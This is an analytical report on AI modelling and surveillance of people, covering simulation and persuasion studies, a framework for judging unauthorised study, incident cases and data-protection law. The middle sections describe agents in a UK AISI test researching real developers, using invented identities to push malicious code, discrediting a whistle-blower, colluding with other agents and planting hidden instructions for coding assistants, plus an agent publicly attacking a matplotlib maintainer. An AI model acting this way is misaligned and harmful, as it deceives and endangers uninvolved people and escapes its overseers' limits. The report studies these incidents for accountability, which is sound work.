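A simulation of a person is meant to produce the answers that person would give to new questions. In one large study of this kind, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments. Language models then took the role of each participant and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

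When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, their answers matched 79.5 per cent of the time, so the last column below shows each simulation's accuracy divided by that figure.

| What the model had to work with | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
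| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| As an open-weight model with further training on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

Headlines tend to use the figure in the last column. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief on the 2024 version, reports that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. Shortening this to "85 per cent accurate" would be a mistake.

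In the first row, a model that had only demographic details matched 60.4 per cent of answers, and a two-hour interview added nine percentage points. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from details that a stranger could often guess. The interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality but not of choices in economic games, where the participants had real money at stake. Extra information that helps a system predict what people say may therefore not help it predict their behaviour.

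A program can predict a group's total accurately and still be wrong about many of its members, or the reverse. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 people support a new road. A program that marks everyone as a supporter is correct for 70 per cent of individuals, but it predicts a unanimous town. A program that marks 700 people at random as supporters gets the town's total exactly right, but is correct for only about 58 per cent of individuals. The second program would be more useful to a pollster, even though its results give no information about any particular person.

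Park and colleagues looked for eight ways in which simulated groups differ from real ones, such as having too little variety of opinion or dividing too neatly along political lines. Giving the model interviews and surveys together, rather than demographic details alone, closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between the simulated and the real group. In economic games, however, the simulated people were implausibly rational, and the extra information did not reduce this. In the first version of the study, accuracy on the survey also differed between political groups, by 12.35 points when the model had only demographic details and by 7.85 points when it had the interviews.

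Other researchers doubt that results like these carry over to real life. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls it a major open question how to validate simulations and whether they generalise to the real world. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly covered subjects with clear goals or visible outcomes, so it was unclear whether simulated people would show the known patterns in real people's privacy attitudes and behaviour. The Stanford HAI brief, which shares authors with the interview study, also says that simulations have some way to go before they can be used reliably.

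These doubts weaken a claim that a company "knows" what its simulated customers would do, but even an inaccurate simulation of a person counts as human modelling.

### Whether persuasion needs a profile

Hammond and colleagues expected groups of agents to combine surveillance with personalised messages. The best evidence on AI persuasion suggests that an AI system can change people's minds without surveillance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Some people instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which showed how far ratings moved without persuasion.

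The AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with. It moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Coaching the debaters on the AI narrowed its lead but did not eliminate it.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and it most likely succeeded because it provided so much. They did not test whether a profile of the listener would have helped.

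Studies have reached different conclusions about how much more persuasive personalisation makes a message. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation in 2025. A persuasive message is therefore poor evidence that its sender had studied the recipient.

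A profile may be more useful for deception than for persuasion, because a deceiver needs a believable pretext more than a good argument. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and others in which agents compiled profiles from public information and used them to write phishing emails. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as those in emails written by human experts. This supports the forecast that agents can take over the attacker's research, though it does not show how much of the success came from the profiles.

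Claims that AI can reprogramme people's beliefs also need a follow-up measurement. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the researchers did not test that.

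### People who agreed and people who never knew

Participants in the interview study knew that researchers would build models of them. Park and colleagues worked with an ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They paid each person $60 for the first session and $30 for the second, warned them that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and let them withdraw even after finishing. Participants in the persuasion experiments also gave informed consent, though the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

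The Reddit and Hacker News users had written their posts for other purposes. Lermen and colleagues limited the risk to them by using accounts that already had a name attached, or by matching two halves of the same account, and they published neither the names nor the code. Someone who wants to expose an anonymous critic would take no such precautions, and data protection law may treat that use very differently from research.

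Consent also affects how accurate a model is likely to be. People who consent can sit through a two-hour interview and later supply the true answers that researchers check the model against. Someone who studies people secretly usually has neither the interview nor the answers. Years of private messages might make up for the missing interview, or even reveal things a person would never tell an interviewer, but published accuracy figures from volunteers cannot show whether they do. An investigator who finds secret profiles can establish what the system recorded about people, but would have to ask those people to learn how much of it is true.

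## Judging whether an AI agent studied people without permission

The answers to four questions determine whether an AI agent studied someone without permission, and they don't depend on whether the agent's guesses about the person were right.

1. What information did the agent take, and about whom? Records of its requests and downloads usually answer this. A break-in at an organisation that keeps personal records doesn't show that the agent reached them, because such organisations also hold many files about nobody in particular.
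2. Did the agent analyse the information or only reach it? An agent that copies a million patient records without opening them has caused a serious breach but learned nothing about any patient. Signs of analysis include a written summary of a person, a guess about something they never stated, and an action that depended on what the agent had read about them.
3. Who had permitted it? The operator, the system's owner and the person concerned may each have a say. Public information is the hardest to judge. A programmer who publishes an email address so that users can report faults has not agreed to let an agent work out how to put pressure on them.
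4. Did a person order it? If nobody did, the investigator has to ask whether the study helped the agent with its assigned task.

If an agent reached information about people but did not analyse it, the case is one of access only. If the agent did analyse it, a person may have ordered the study, or the agent may have begun it as a step in its task. The agent may also have studied people for its own ends, which is the possibility that causes the most alarm. To show that it did, an investigator would need evidence that the study served neither an instruction nor the task. Possible cases include an agent that went on collecting details about people after finishing its work and one that kept profiles of the same people across unrelated tasks.

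### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case of an agent studying people on its own initiative comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. The exercise used seven models and two simulated networks, and agents had to find a protected piece of data in a network. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, ran 43 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran 35 times.

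In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one run. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions, so these numbers don't compare them fairly. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the total does not mean that agents targeted 19 people.

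That agent had failed to solve the exercise by the permitted means. It then searched the internet for anything connected with the simulated network and found a developer's software project whose name matched a keyword from the exercise. It found a second developer through a similar coincidence. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the exercise would install the first developer's software, and that it could therefore take control of the machine by adding malicious code to the project.

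To add code, the agent needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. According to The Hacker News, the agent gathered public information about both developers, confirmed that one email address was in use, and estimated from past contributions when its target would be online. It then submitted the malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The effort lasted 34 hours.

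A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and the agent tried to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

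The first two questions are easy to answer here. The agent took public, mostly professional information about two real people, and it analysed at least some of it, since estimating when someone will be online means predicting their behaviour. This was very simple human modelling. A colleague in another time zone might make the same estimate before sending a message. The modelling was objectionable because of how the agent used the estimate.

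Permission is more complicated, because reading the developers' public pages and deceiving one of the developers were separate acts. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had not told them to avoid the open internet or social engineering, because it was not clear that models with alignment training (training to act as people intend) needed such instructions. Reading a public page was therefore close to what AISI allowed, but nobody had agreed to the deception. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and the developers did not know they were involved.

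Nobody instructed the agent to study the developers. AISI says the agent acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. On this account, the agent studied the developers because one of them might help it reach the protected data.

### Appeals to other agents

An agent in the AISI test also tried to recruit other agents. It posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with agents attempting the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this happened in a different run from the one in which the maintainer was pressured.

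The later agents' use of the accounts is good evidence of coordination, because they could not have guessed the login details. It was also collusion, since AISI had not wanted the agents to work together. Through such a channel, an agent could pass on what it had learned about the people it studied to agents that had never looked them up. But AISI describes agents handing over only accounts and files, which isn't evidence that they shared profiles of people.

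The agent that pressed the maintainer also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. These were attempts to take over the assistants and had little to do with cooperation.

### Anthropic's reply about the test conditions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses that the conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then standard in its hacking tests, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally available models. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the exercise very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules.

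AISI accepts all of this and says its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But it found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the impossible task cannot be the whole explanation.

Anthropic does not treat the conditions as a full excuse either, and calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Its own experiment supports that judgement. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the company replayed the incident from a point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent under similar conditions. Much of that difference must come from Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic started the replays from a point on the path to an attack, so 83 per cent is not the chance that Mythos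 5 will attack someone during such an exercise. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of runs.

The conditions are a good reason not to expect the same rate among ordinary customers. They don't affect whether the developers had given permission, because an operator that gives its agents internet access can't consent on behalf of everyone those agents might find online.

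### Whether the agent took the developers for real people

An agent that researches real people because it believes they are invented characters in a game is mistaken, which is different from knowingly targeting strangers. The Mythos 5 transcript contains evidence for both readings. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that early in the run the agent rejected one method because causing real harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote that "this is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued. Yet iTnews reports that the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

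Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much that conclusion mattered. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its transcript with a summary, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

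It took about four additions on average before Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when left to continue the task, it attacked every time, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

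A mistaken belief that the maintainer was invented therefore can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way.

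The agent's most important conclusion about the person it was studying was wrong, and it helped the agent carry out its task. An investigator who finds "the target is fictional" in a transcript should check what evidence the agent had before accepting it as an innocent explanation.

The researchers think the model was probably biased towards completing its task rather than towards some other aim, though they say this is hard to analyse. They rely on the model's own reasoning and answers, which they cannot independently verify, and they lack details of its training. Anthropic reached similar conclusions, but the two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had investigated separately. AISI has given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

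### How often agents look people up

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how far each model went towards attacking someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
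| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

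The earliest stage, investigating a target, matters more than the last for judging unauthorised study. All eight models frequently investigated an outside target, including the two that never tried to deliver malicious code. The researchers class this stage as having no effects outside the exercise, which is reasonable in a study of attacks because looking something up changes nothing on the target's computer. But a count of attacks will miss an agent that researches someone without going on to attack them. Some targets may also have been companies or software projects, so the study doesn't show how often the models researched individual people.

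The same problem affects searches of old records. iTnews reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests after the incident. A scan for unsanctioned actions could overlook an agent that only read about someone, unless the scan's designers had decided that this counts. AISI has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those controls could also stop an agent from looking up strangers.

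### Break-ins and leaks

Several cases that sound like surveillance involve access to personal information, but no one has shown that the agents studied anyone. The Australian health portal that OpenAI's agents broke into in June 2026 belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A health portal can hold the records of named patients, statistics about millions of people, or both. Prime Minister Albanese's statement that agents broke in establishes that they lacked the owner's permission. To show that the agents studied patients, an investigator would need to know which files they opened and what they did with the contents.

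OpenAI's agents also posted images from 53 ChatGPT users. They clearly lacked permission, because someone who gives a chatbot a picture has not agreed to its publication. The pictures may also show other people, who had even less say. But an agent can post an image without working out anything about the people in it, so the posting is evidence of disclosure, not human modelling. The people affected may well consider disclosure more harmful than being modelled.

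Private messages raise a further problem because one party may let an assistant read a conversation without the other's agreement. This problem applies to Reuters' report about Meta's AI model Muse and messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Anyone judging the case has to compare Meta's reply to the report with each of the four questions separately. For example, a promise not to train a model on private messages would not establish whether the system had read or summarised them.

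Spain's data protection authority has received its first notice of an attack on personal data by an AI agent, though earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed or unreported. European law generally requires an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it, when the organisation may not yet know what the intruder read. A notice can establish that personal data was at risk, but the agent's transcript would be much better evidence of who sent the agent and whether it analysed the data.

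### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions, disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months. The researchers had also used AI to profile the forum's users. Some of the comments claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor and a survivor of rape.

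For some of the comments, one language model read a user's posting history and inferred the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A second model then used this profile to write a reply meant to change the user's mind. This is human modelling by any definition, and it went further than anything the AISI agent is known to have inferred about the developers.

The profiles seem to have made the comments only slightly more persuasive. In the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, personalised comments changed users' minds about 18 per cent of the time and generic ones about 17 per cent. The users still lost control over what strangers inferred about them.

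The researchers operated the software and had permitted everything it did, but the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not consented to the study. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. An ethics committee can judge whether a study may proceed without consent, but it can't consent on behalf of the people studied. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

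The researchers had also told the model in its instructions that the users had agreed to take part. An investigator who read only the model's side of the record could have concluded that the profiling was authorised. Investigators need to check a statement of consent in a transcript with the people who supposedly gave it.

The researchers said they reviewed the comments before posting them. The software therefore had little freedom to decide whom to study or what to do with the results, and describing it as an AI system that chose to profile people would be misleading.

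### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a person to be involved in such contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

According to Shambaugh, the agent searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked elsewhere on the internet for personal information about him. In a public post, the agent claimed that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and a wish to protect his position. Nobody has shown that this was true, but inferring a person's motives from their record is human modelling. Readers could check the contents of the post themselves without relying on Shambaugh.

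The agent may have used only public material. Shambaugh had made his work public so that others could use and check it, and he had not invited a judgement of his character. People also write hostile posts about one another using such material, often lawfully, but an agent can do it in minutes, and the person it writes about may have nobody to complain to.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had not told it to write the attack. They had given it a written personality that encouraged strong opinions and pushing back. If this is accurate, nobody ordered the study, but a person had made a hostile response more likely. But an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to deny giving the order, and outsiders cannot easily check the operator's account.

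Of these cases, this one comes closest to an agent studying someone for its own purposes. The agent's task was to contribute code, and publicly attacking a maintainer was unlikely to get code accepted, so the attack could be described as retaliation. But the personality file is a simpler explanation, and the agent did use the post to press Shambaugh to change his decision. Running the agent many times with a neutral personality would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it still researched and attacked people who turned it down, and kept doing so when it had other work to submit elsewhere, the case for an independent aim would be much stronger.

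### Access, study and purpose

The Medicare break-in shows only access, while the posted images show access and disclosure. The Signal report and the Spanish notice don't establish study without evidence that an AI system analysed the information. The AISI test shows an AI system studying people for a task, and the matplotlib case probably does too. In Zurich, people ordered the study. None of these cases shows agents modelling people for their own purposes.

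In both cases where an agent apparently began studying someone on its own initiative, it chose a person whose approval it needed. Open-source maintainers are easy to research because they work in public, and they decide whether to accept an outsider's code. Someone investigating other agents could start with the people who had the power to refuse those agents something, such as moderators, administrators and reviewers.

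| Case | Information | What the agent or software did with it | Did a person order it? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test, July 2026 | Public details of two developers | Estimated when its target would be online, then pressed a maintainer | No | Study for a task |
| Medicare portal | Depends on which files the agents opened | Broke into the portal | No order shown | Access only |
| ChatGPT users' images | Images from 53 users | Posted them | No order shown | Access and disclosure |
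| Muse and Signal | Private messages | Analysis would have to be shown | Depends on who gave the system access | Study not established |
| Notice to Spain's authority | Personal data | Attacked it | A notice alone cannot settle this | Study not established |
| University of Zurich, disclosed 2025 | Reddit posting histories | Inferred traits and wrote tailored replies | Yes, the researchers | Study ordered by people |
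| matplotlib, February 2026 | Public contributions and personal information | Inferred motives and published an attack | The operator says not | Probably study for a task |

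## Drafting and applying rules against AI surveillance of people

Laws against hacking already cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to read patients' files, but they do much less for the open-source maintainers and Reddit users whom AI systems studied from public pages. A rule against AI surveillance has to protect people in that position, and its drafters have six questions to answer.

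1. Whom does the rule bind? It could be a state, a developer, an operator or the AI system itself. A rule about the system's own conduct works only through training and technical controls.
2. Which act does it forbid? Collecting, combining, inferring, keeping and disclosing information are separate acts. A ban on disclosure alone would let a company keep a secret file on everybody. A ban on all inference would stop a calendar assistant from noticing that a colleague usually replies in the morning.
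3. Whose consent lifts it? If a man shows an assistant his sister's letter about her illness, he has agreed and she has not.
4. What exceptions does it have? Police officers, researchers and journalists all have reasons to study people who would refuse if asked.
5. How does anyone prove a breach? People seldom know that someone has profiled them, so a rule that depends on their complaints will catch few breaches.
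6. What follows a breach? A company may treat a small fine as the price of a useful file. An order to delete the file takes away much of the reason for making it.

### What European and international rules forbid

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans a short list of practices, most of which bear on surveillance:

- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
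- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
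- live facial recognition by police in public places, apart from a few uses such as searching for a missing person.

This precision makes the bans easier to enforce but also easier to avoid. The biometric ban prohibits a company from deducing a woman's politics from her face, but not from her Reddit comments. Article 5 would also not cover an agent that compiles a dossier on a stranger from public pages, unless someone used the dossier for one of the listed purposes. The Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so an intelligence service may use them in ways that Article 5 forbids to businesses.

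The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their health, reliability or movements. This definition covers most modelling of people, even when the data comes from public posts.

The GDPR can allow profiling without consent, which is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can rely instead on its "legitimate interests", provided that the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh them. That person can then object. Information about health, politics, religion or sexual orientation has stronger protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice extended this to sensitive facts that can be deduced from ordinary ones, in a case about published names of partners, which could reveal a person's sexual orientation. There is an exception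 for information that people have manifestly made public themselves.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, under which AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Its wording is the broadest of the texts discussed here, but it does not define mass surveillance and is not legally binding.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states that ratify it to protect privacy, provide remedies and assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. It does not itself ban any particular kind of surveillance. The duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them, and each state has some choice about how to deal with other companies.

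| Choice | AI Act, Article 5 | GDPR | UNESCO recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Suppliers and users of AI systems, except people using them privately | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and those that process it for them | Nobody in law | States that ratify it |
| Forbidden act | A list of practices | Using personal data without a legal ground, among others | Social scoring and mass surveillance | None in particular |
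| Does consent lift it? | Generally not | Sometimes | No provision | Left to national law |
| Main exceptions | Defence, national security, some research | National security, purely household use | None for mass surveillance | Defence, national security, some research |
| Proof | Authorities investigate | The organisation must show that it complied | States report on progress | States report to one another |
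| Consequence | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and compensation | None | Remedies under national law |

Each EU country decides whether its own public bodies can receive these fines. The three binding texts also allow exceptions for national security, where a state's surveillance is likely to be most extensive. Human rights law does apply there, but Shany (2025) points out in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that it developed mainly to restrain states and is hard to apply to technology companies. He proposes an international bill of rights for AI, beginning with non-binding principles, because existing texts are mostly either very general or very technical.

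### Applying data protection law to agents

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. An agent that starts researching someone mid-task seems to have made both decisions itself. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* lists uncertainty about who the controller is as a risk of agents, along with overly broad purposes for using data and access to more data than a task needs.

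The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* states that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information. Richard Nevinson, a director at the ICO, said in October 2026 that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and use of agents. An enquiry isn't a finding that any of them broke the law.

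According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggests that organisations register each agent with a named owner, a set purpose and defined permissions. An investigator could then quickly find out who was responsible for an agent and whether a dossier it had compiled was related to its purpose. The ICO also doubts that one explanation at the start is enough, because an agent may use different sources and send data to different recipients each time it runs. It accepts that more notices and approvals may be necessary, even though they would slow users down.

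Consent is harder to settle. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, gives the example of an agent that goes through someone's contacts to send invitations. The user may have agreed to this, but the contacts have not. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and to write to its marketing platform. If the agent moves data from one to the other, it uses the customers' information in a way that nobody agreed to. A rule that covers only which systems an agent may open would miss this, so the rule also has to cover what the agent uses the data for.

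According to *From Rights to Runtime*, existing privacy laws in places as different as California, Brazil and Singapore mostly converge on principles that include purpose limitation (using data only for a stated purpose) and data minimisation (taking no more than the purpose needs). In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office plans to publish guidance in spring 2027 that should clarify how these principles apply to AI agents.

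### Rules about the AI system's own conduct

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed three rules for AI in *The New York Times* in 2017. One would bar an AI system from keeping or disclosing confidential information without the source's explicit approval. The rule is short enough to remember, and it would give the sender of a private message a say in whether the recipient's assistant may store it.

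The rule protects the source of the information, who may not be the person the information describes. If a man tells an assistant about his sister's illness, he is the source, and his approval is enough. The rule also doesn't cover public information or inference. GPT-4 worked out that a Reddit user was in Melbourne from a remark about a road junction, and it could have done so without keeping or disclosing anything confidential. Another of Etzioni's rules partly addresses this by subjecting an AI system to the same laws as its human operator.

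Developers now have their own rules against surveillance. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to profile people or gather their private information without authorisation, and several of their other prohibitions resemble Article 5. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. These policies are contracts, so they bind customers, not the model, and the company can change them or agree on different terms with a particular customer.

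Behaviour specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to act, come closer to Etzioni's idea. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instructs the model not to help compile sensitive private details about someone without a clear, legitimate purpose, and to take particular care when it can browse the web. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values the model should weigh.

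Unlike a fine, a developer's specification could stop a model from compiling an unrequested dossier on someone, but only if training makes the model follow the specification. Mythos 5 researched and deceived a software maintainer despite its alignment training. Outsiders can use a specification to show that a model departed from its developer's stated intentions, but the law determines whether the person it studied has any remedy.

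### Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

In 2026, a contract term on surveillance led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and one of its customers, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

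Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude presented a supply chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that was true, Anthropic's term on surveillance would have restricted the department little. The department objected to a company deciding what the military could do. A supplier that can object in the middle of an operation is a real problem for an army, whatever it objects to.

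Anthropic had a reason to want more than a promise to obey the law, because the law permits a good deal of surveillance. A report to the US Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, acknowledged that intelligence agencies buy commercial data that covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information they could once get only by targeting someone. An AI system could combine such data into profiles of millions of people, and it is far from clear that this would be illegal. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), also pointed to the amount of data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

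The department had used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts reached different results.

| | California federal court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The department retaliated unlawfully | The exclusion followed from a refused contract term |
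| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Exclusion remains in force |

The difference in the laws explains much of the split. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court needed to find only that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work when lives depended on it, not that there was any hostile motive. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

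The wording of the laws less easily explains why the courts disagreed about free speech, because both cases rested on the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California court found that the department had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, but the appeals court saw an ordinary contract dispute.

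The exclusion stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that a reversal is possible, but estimating how likely it is would also require counting the requests that the court turned down. On 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

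The appeals court decided that the department could exclude a supplier whose restrictions it considered dangerous. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

Anthropic's term was limited as a rule against surveillance. It protected only Americans and bound only one customer, and the department could look for another supplier. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) to leaving the question to private negotiations, and blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards. This is the most persuasive position in the dispute, because a law would bind every supplier and agency and would resolve the department's complaint that a company was setting the limits.

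### Bills in Congress and campaigners' demands

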